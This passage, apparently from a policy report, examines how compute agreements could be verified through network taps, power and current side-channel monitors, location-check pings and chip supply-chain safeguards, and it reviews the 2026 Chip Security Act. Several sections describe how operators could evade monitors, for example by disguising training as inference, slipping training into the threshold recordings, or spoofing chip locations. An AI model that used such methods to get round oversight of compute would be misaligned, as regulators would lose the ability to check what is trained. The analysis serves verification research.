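The design is also less suitable for data centres that train models, since they have a legitimate reason to send out terabytes of weights. The hash would show which weights left, but the verifier would need other evidence of how the developer produced them.

Monitors on the network between accelerators could provide some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such taps as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Some versions could work with existing chips, though the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. The report identifies the analysis as an open problem, since someone still has to develop a method for establishing from this traffic that the cluster did only the declared work. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps inside the data centre to later work.

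### More accelerators behind each boundary

A monitor at the NIC records less as NVLink joins more GPUs together, as the earlier example with 1,152 GPUs showed. The last two rows extend that example to larger, hypothetical groups.

| GPUs in each NVLink group | Number of groups | Gradients sent over the network per GPU and step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 144 | 1.5 GB |
| 72 | 16 | 0.16 GB |
| 576 | 2 | 0.01 GB |
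| 1,152 | 1 | None |

Even in the third row, the NICs would carry enough traffic to show that the two groups were working together, and the encrypted-cluster protocol would control which groups could do so. But in the last row, monitors at the NICs would detect nothing of the run except the training text going in and the finished model coming out.

This matters for limits on network speed, which five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 4 bytes per token, the group would need only about 1 MB/s to send out all its text. Sending 6 GB of gradients at that speed would take more than an hour and a half, compared with 0.15 seconds for the arithmetic in one step. The limit would therefore let the group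 serve customers but make ordinary training across groups impractically slow, although methods that exchange gradients only occasionally would be slowed less.

The limit does not prevent training inside the group. At 50% utilisation, 128 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, the size above which Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training runs. Newer chips would need less time. A regulator that relied on the network would have to reduce the permitted group size as chips improved, which conflicts with Nvidia's move to larger racks.

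One response would be to put interlocks inside the rack, on NVLink and its switches. They would record far more of the traffic, but Nvidia makes both the GPUs and the switches, so a regulator would depend on the company that designed the accelerator. The regulator would lose the main advantage of the NIC, which is that a different company can supply it.

Another option would be to put the whole rack in one enclosure and treat it as a single large accelerator. The interlocks would go on the rack's outside links, and the guarantee processor would add up the counts of the GPUs inside. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they do not have to fit a particular chip so closely. But an attacker who opened one would get access to 72 GPUs at once.

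Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 44,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have an interruption about every 26 days. Many of Meta's interruptions came from faulty hardware, so inspectors might have to open and reseal the racks fairly often. Spare GPUs inside the enclosure would help. They should be easier to use in Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

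Designers could also move the NIC into the accelerator's package, as they once moved the memory controller onto the processor. Other companies could then no longer replace it, much as Nvidia could no longer supply the memory controller for Intel's processors after 2008. A regulator could still put a monitor on the cable or the network switch, but the monitor would have no direct access to HBM, and the data might already be encrypted with keys that the accelerator's designer controlled. A gateway at the edge of the data centre would work as before, because its position does not depend on how the designers divide up the machines inside.

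## Monitoring power and current from outside

A meter on the electricity supply, like a gateway at the edge of a data centre, keeps working when designers rearrange the hardware inside, because the current still has to come from outside wherever they put the memory controller. A new chip will draw current in a different pattern, so a verifier would need new recordings but could measure in much the same place.

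Unlike on-chip telemetry, readings from an external probe do not pass through the operator's software. If the verifier owns and guards the probe, the operator can mislead the verifier only by changing the workload.

### Why current reveals something about the work

A chip computes by charging and discharging its wires and transistors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for its power:

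P = α · C · V² · f + P₀

C is the capacitance of the circuits, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of the circuits that switch in a cycle. P₀ is the power the machine draws without computing, for example through leakage and cooling.

The fraction α depends on the program. Large matrix multiplications keep the arithmetic units busy, so the current is high. When the units wait for memory, fewer circuits switch and the current falls. The forward and backward passes of a training step are mostly arithmetic. The weight update at the end of the step, which inference doesn't have, mostly moves data, so it tends to cause a short dip in current.

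### Recognising training

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a close relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples per second. The GPU ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting. They reduced each recording to 30 features, mostly the share of the signal in different frequency bands. One random forest separated AI from non-AI workloads, and a second separated training from inference.

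The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz, so the classifier was still right about 95% of the time with only one sample in 256.

They also made 680 recordings of four attempts to disguise training as inference. The table gives the share of training detected.

| Classifier | Three of the attempts | The hardest attempt |
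|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary recordings only | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Also trained on the other attempts | At least 99% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for the dip | Not applied | At least 98% |

On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, attempts to fool the classifier slowed training by 28% to 69%. Scher and Thiergart had expected that an operator could fool such classifiers with a fairly small loss of performance, so these results are better for verifiers than they feared. But the classifier did worst on a disguise it had not been trained on, and a verifier cannot know in advance which disguises an operator will try.

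### Checking that work matches a declaration

Scher and Thiergart also described an approach in which inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the machines are running approved work, and record the signals. Later, the inspectors only check whether the signals still match, without needing the code. This approach does not require the verifier to anticipate disguises.

A classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training, but a mismatch means only that the work does not resemble what the operator declared. Secret training is also harder to hide from this check, because it has to look like particular approved jobs rather than just unlike training.

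*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. It seems to be the first such test with signals measured outside the chip.

1. It learns from recordings of declared work only: generating text, reading prompts and idling.
2. It divides new recordings into five-second windows and scores how much each one differs from the declared work.
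3. A separate set of declared recordings fixes the threshold, at the score that 5% of them exceed.
4. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold. A new window starts every second.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, among text generation. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

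It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. There was no false alarm while the GPU was generating text, but a test this short cannot rule out a rate of up to about six per hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 GPUs would mean about 11,000 an hour. One probe could perhaps cover many GPUs, but Kimpson did not test this.

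The method also depends heavily on the recordings of declared work.

| Problem with the recordings | Result | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Only text generation in both sets | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Only text generation in the first set, but idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No |
| Training in either set | Hidden training missed | No |

A little training in the threshold set can raise the threshold enough to hide a training run. If 5% of the windows contain training, the 5% with the highest scores are mostly training, and the threshold rises to their level. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of declared work reduced detection of the best-hidden run to zero.

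Inspectors can run known training and check whether the monitor flags it. This would expose the failure in the second row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not expose a small amount of training in the threshold set, because in that case the monitor still flagged over 99% of openly run training while missing the hidden run. Inspectors must therefore ensure that the operator cannot train during the recordings. They also need recordings from several days, because a monitor that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

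The test used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody adapted the disguises to the detector. The probe also missed the current that the card draws through its PCIe slot. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record every kind of work it does with them.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same GPU also detected all 188 episodes, so checking against a declaration did not clearly improve detection. Its main advantage is that the verifier needs examples of training only to test the monitor. Classifiers trained elsewhere may not transfer well. Of the two that Gargiulo and Kulp published, one missed the best-hidden run completely, and the other detected it but also classified all prompt reading as training.

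An alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation, because the monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time the GPU spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

Checking a compute limit means counting operations, and energy use is a poor guide to that count. On an A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU before the H100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, but the data being processed also changed the energy per operation by a factor of almost two.

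They calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a share of what the chip can do. The limit is the smaller of an energy limit and a capacity limit:

Energy: (h · (r₁ − r₂) + ΔP₀ / F) / r₃

Capacity: (1 − h) · γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r₂ and r₁ of energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least r₃ per operation. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the power the chip draws when it isn't computing, F is the chip's peak speed, and γ is how much faster hidden work can run in another number format.

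If the verifier knows that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, r₁ is 2.19 picojoules and r₂ is 1.10. With 8-bit hidden work, r₃ is 0.51 picojoules and γ is 2. ΔP₀ is 41 watts and F is 312 trillion operations per second, so ΔP₀/F adds 0.13 picojoules. The worst case is h = 0.42, where both limits come to about 1.16. The chip could therefore do hidden work equal to about 116% of its normal capacity. This can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

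This is an upper limit, and no real program may reach it. The most that Kimpson and colleagues actually hid was 41%. The limit falls if the verifier knows more:

| What the verifier knows or can assume | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also its energy cost, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as a real language model did in tests | 7.1% |
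| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 5.9% |

The step to 34% is the difficult one because no verifier can yet determine the clock speed independently, and until one can, the limit stays near 100%. Even 5.9% could matter. If that figure held for a whole data centre, which nobody has shown, an operator with 20,000 A100s could hide about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is more than the EU's threshold.

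### The power of a whole data centre

A meter at the entrance to a data centre could detect training from regular swings in power draw. In a large run, thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then exchange gradients, about once a second, and their power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1, where power swung by tens of megawatts.

The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or a slow GPU delays the others. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore adapts a method from sonar. The adapted method measures the strength of each frequency in overlapping 16-second pieces, then looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from piece to piece. In simulations with moderate drift, it detected all of the training, while a test for a fixed frequency detected 23%. Even with extreme drift, it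 detected 96% in five-minute observations, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary smart meters would be far too slow because they typically record every 15 minutes or hour.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant data centre would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the combined test detected 87% of these runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

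In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had published false-positive rates for detecting training from power. These figures provide some, but they come from simulated data. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. Inference in regular batches could cause false alarms, and at a site with permission for some training, the meter could not distinguish a small permitted run from a large forbidden one.

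Energy storage could also smooth out the rhythm before it reaches the meter, and operators may install storage simply to protect the grid. The verifier could then put the meter between the storage and the accelerators, but if the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to move closer to the chips. Integrating the power supply could therefore make this kind of monitor harder to use, even though integrating the memory controller does not.

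### Looking for undeclared sites

Slow utility meters can still help to find undeclared data centres. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a group of 16 H100s, the most that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. With its servers and cooling, the group draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households.

About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most use much less at night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had the nearly constant load of an AI cluster. A cluster with its own meter should therefore be easy to find, but one behind a factory's meter would not be. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, finding such clusters would take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out.

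British Columbia's power company set a good precedent by comparing the electricity entering its lines with the amounts on customers' meters. It was looking for cannabis growers who stole power, at up to 4,000 sites drawing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and it cut the theft by over 80%. But an AI developer could generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that a utility would notice the 10 megawatts drawn by a 10,000-GPU site but could not tell from the load alone that it was for AI.

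### Which model, and which data

Scher and Thiergart think general measurements such as power are unlikely to help determine which data or architecture a developer used. Detailed signals can reveal more when nobody is trying to hide anything. Kimpson and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field, and Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that recovered weights or users' text from physical signals. Operators will therefore have good reason to worry about a fast probe beside their chips, even though it would not reliably identify a model they were trying to disguise.

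Checking the model and data would still require partial re-execution. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, power readings help check that the declared jobs account for all the computing in the data centre.

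## Who can install a monitor, and who can check it

A verifier can buy a current probe from many companies and needs only the site owner's permission to clamp it around a cable. For a monitor inside an accelerator, the chip's designer has to build it in or sign the firmware that runs it. As more of a computer's components move into the chip package, fewer companies can install a monitor, and outsiders find it harder to check.

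### Fewer companies to ask

Around 2002, Intel, Nvidia, VIA and SiS all made northbridges, so a government that wanted a monitor beside a PC's memory controller could have asked any of them. If the controllers are on an accelerator's die, a government has to ask the accelerator's designer, usually Nvidia. The designer need not do all the work, because chip companies routinely buy ready-made circuit designs from one another. Petrie therefore expects that adding security blocks to a die would be standard procedure, but Nvidia would still decide whether to include the blocks and where to put them.

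Installing a monitor in HBM requires the help of a memory maker, and Koopmanschap and Barten list only three: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. A regulator would probably have to persuade all three, because an accelerator company could buy its memory from any that refused.

More companies could supply a monitor that sits outside the processor package. Several network and cloud companies design NICs, and a company with no other role in the chip industry could build a gateway for a data centre, though the owner would still have to let someone install it.

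Having so few suppliers also helps regulators. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI accelerators, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored building, without needing a monitor in the chip. However, none of these five companies is headquartered in mainland China, so a Chinese verifier who distrusted their chips would have trouble finding another supplier of the same quality.

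### How long a monitor would take to spread

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware, 3.7 to 7.9 years, is the sum of two periods. Adding the monitor to all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years, which is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Once the new chips are on sale, older ones would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, a range that comes from the research group Epoch AI. If work began in January 2027, the process would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

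The estimate also assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing quickly. Suppose computing power grows by a factor g each year, all the growth is in new chips and nobody scraps the old ones. After t years, the old chips' share is

1 / gᵗ

After three years, the old chips have 12.5% of total computing power if the total doubles every year, and 36% if it grows by 40% a year.

Old chips would also remain useful for smaller models. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, including 4.5 million that Epoch AI did not trace to a particular company. Nobody can add an integrated monitor to these chips. If those 4.5 million were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for 450 clusters of 10,000, each able to pass the EU's threshold in just over three weeks.

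*Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne and colleagues at CNAS, gives a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to 4 years for development and about 4 years for the new chips to spread. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Aarne worked on both.

Other ways of adding a monitor are faster but less secure.

| Type of monitor | Whose help it needs | Works on existing chips? | Likely time |
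|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The accelerator's designer | No | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Retrofitted hardware, such as a NIC | A company that makes the part, and the owner | Yes | 2–4 years if retrofitting is straightforward |
| Firmware | The company that signs the firmware | Yes, if the chip has suitable parts | Faster than new hardware |
| Software on the host processor | Any developer, and the owner | Yes | Faster than new hardware |

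Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components on each accelerator, and that some of these components have their own firmware. A verifier who could not persuade Nvidia to install a monitor might persuade one of the other companies, though the monitor could then observe only what that company's component handles.

Anyone can write monitoring software for the host processor, and attestation can then show that the right program started. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using this approach to build records of how a developer trained a model.

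Retrofits may be the only hardware option for a country that cannot buy the newest chips. An international agreement would have to cover the chips that such a country already owns, and its government is unlikely to wait eight years for new ones. But an owner can separate a retrofitted monitor from its accelerator more easily than a monitor on the die, so the retrofitted monitor needs an enclosure or regular inspections.

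### The verifier's fear of a rigged chip

A verifier who relies on a chip's reports has to know that nobody has tampered with its design or manufacture. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the possible attacks and the defences, and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues mention three of the attacks:

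- A supplier hides a malicious circuit in a ready-made design that the chip company buys.
- The factory changes the impurities in the silicon that determine how transistors behave, so the chip works differently although its layout looks the same.
- Someone puts a different die in the package.

No update can fix any of these once the chip is in use. The first attack reaches a chip by the same route that Petrie's security blocks could take, so someone would have to check those blocks too. The third is probably a growing concern as designers split accelerators into more dies.

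Ordinary factory tests are little help in finding malicious circuits. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a paper mainly about simpler chips such as microcontrollers, explains that these tests check whether a part gives the right outputs, so a malicious circuit that stays inactive during the test will pass. Companies use more thorough methods only on small samples.

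How well inspecting a small sample of chips detects tampering depends on the attack. A back door in the design is in every chip, so inspectors who know how to recognise it need to examine only one. If someone has swapped a die in 10 accelerators out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one of them. Ten rigged accelerators would hardly affect a count of FLOPs, but one could be enough to leak a signing key or a model's weights.

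Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral organisations could carry out the checks, and companies would need a way to share manufacturing data without revealing their secrets. A guarantee processor would be a good candidate for the strictest checks, because it is much simpler than a GPU and many other checks would depend on it.

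An open design could reassure both sides, because the verifier could look for deliberate flaws that let insiders avoid the rules, and the owner could look for hidden surveillance. But auditors would find it hard to check monitoring circuits spread throughout an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest keeping the guarantee processor in its own blocks on the die and publishing only the design of those blocks. Nvidia could then keep the rest secret. Auditors would still have to confirm that the factory built the published design, and that the secret part of the chip gave the monitor accurate data.

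The alternative is a system in which neither side has to trust a particular chip, such as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies a similar approach to agreements between rival states and also favours equipment that can be installed in existing data centres.

### The owner's fear of surveillance and shutdown

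Owners worry that a monitor could spy on them or switch off their machines. Nvidia's slogan on this is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," which supporters of tracking quote in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

Nvidia has commercial reasons to be careful. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied having any back doors, but its accelerator designs are secret, so outsiders could not easily check the denial.

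CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares such tracking to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device backed by the US National Security Agency, whose keys the government could access. American companies lost business, while European and Asian competitors advertised their products as more private. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) also treats Clipper as a warning but offers Apple's Secure Enclave as a better model. This part of an iPhone helps ensure that the phone runs only legitimate firmware and operating systems, and it has no back door for the government.

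The comparison with Apple is a little generous, because the Secure Enclave protects a phone's owner from thieves, whereas a governance monitor partly protects other people from the chip's owner. As an incentive for companies, CNAS would exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. This could make the monitor worth having for a buyer who would otherwise get no chips, but it would not remove the fear that a foreign government might later misuse the monitor.

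### How a location check works

Checking a chip's location requires much less of the hardware than checking what it computes. CNAS describes a method in which the chip exchanges short messages, called pings, with servers in known places, called landmarks.

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip, where the owner cannot read it, and keeps a record of the matching public key. The exporter records where the buyer will use the chip.
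2. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number immediately and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key.
5. The server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. It repeats the test and keeps the shortest time, because congestion on the network can only add delay. Other landmarks can narrow down the area.

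If t is the total time, p the shortest time in which the chip can sign, and c the speed of light, the greatest distance is

d = c · (t − p) / 2

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a Malaysian data centre. A landmark server in Singapore gets a signed reply from the chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign, which leaves at most 3 milliseconds for the signal to travel both ways, so the chip is within 450 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal would take more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back, excluding signing time.

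A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply can have causes other than distance. CSIS reports that critics worry smugglers could deceive the check with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. These tricks work against checks based on internet addresses, but they seem much less effective against timing checks, because they can only make a chip in China look further from Singapore.

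A stolen key is a more serious problem. If smugglers could copy the key, they could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the pings and send the accelerator to China. They could do the same if the key were in a removable part of the server. Integration helps here because a signing circuit on the GPU die moves with the GPU.

The chip must also reply promptly, even when busy. If the Malaysian chip waits 10 milliseconds before signing, it could be almost anywhere in Southeast Asia. CSIS estimates that a firmware update for rapid replies would cost less than $1 million. A network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost another $2.5–12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. By comparison, designing a leading AI GPU costs over $500 million.

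The check uses only a random number and a signature, so it works wherever the memory controller is and reveals nothing about how the owner uses the chip. CNAS sees this as a privacy advantage, but it is also the check's main limitation for AI governance. A chip in Singapore could be training a model for anyone, including an American university or a Chinese military contractor, to use CSIS's examples.

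Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that researchers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that he and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and location by satellite, network layout or ping. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

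Inspections are still useful when a chip does not reply. CSIS warns that a missing reply does not prove smuggling, because many data centres have no outside connection and large cloud companies do not run all their chips at once. Feldgoise recommends inspections as a supplement, to follow up suspicious cases.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The legislation is meant to stop smuggling, mainly to China, and does not limit training. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

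A House committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main parts. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the tracking options as inspections, company statements and pings. The Act could therefore take effect without any new circuit in a chip. It could also allow methods that fail CSET's criteria.

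Rehman, who has no legal training and says so, raises two reasonable objections. Periodic audits need not be surprise visits, so owners could prepare for them. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The deadlines have also become longer:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
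| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting tampering and failed checks | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | At Commerce's discretion |

Commerce would have two more years after the assessment to require the stronger mechanisms, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment. On the other hand, CSIS objected that the original six-month deadline was far too short for hardware, since major chip changes usually take two to three years. One year is still too short for such changes, but it may be enough for firmware and landmarks.

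The Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to that bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

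On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the package. On 4 December, negotiators were expected to publish the final text within days, and its wording may differ from the March version.

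The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's response in private was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

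This is one lawmaker's recollection, and Foster sponsors the bill, but other evidence makes it believable. In 2025, independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. That December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The association may have had a harder task in mind, such as resisting a state that tries to extract the keys. Nvidia could probably make its chips answer pings fairly soon, but protecting the keys against such an attacker would take much longer.

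The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says it forbids back doors, kill switches and spyware. CSIS is critical of the bill but agrees that the original draft avoided mandatory kill switches. It adds that the later assessment could consider features that slow a chip down. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This would give chip owners a stronger reason to fear a remote shutdown.
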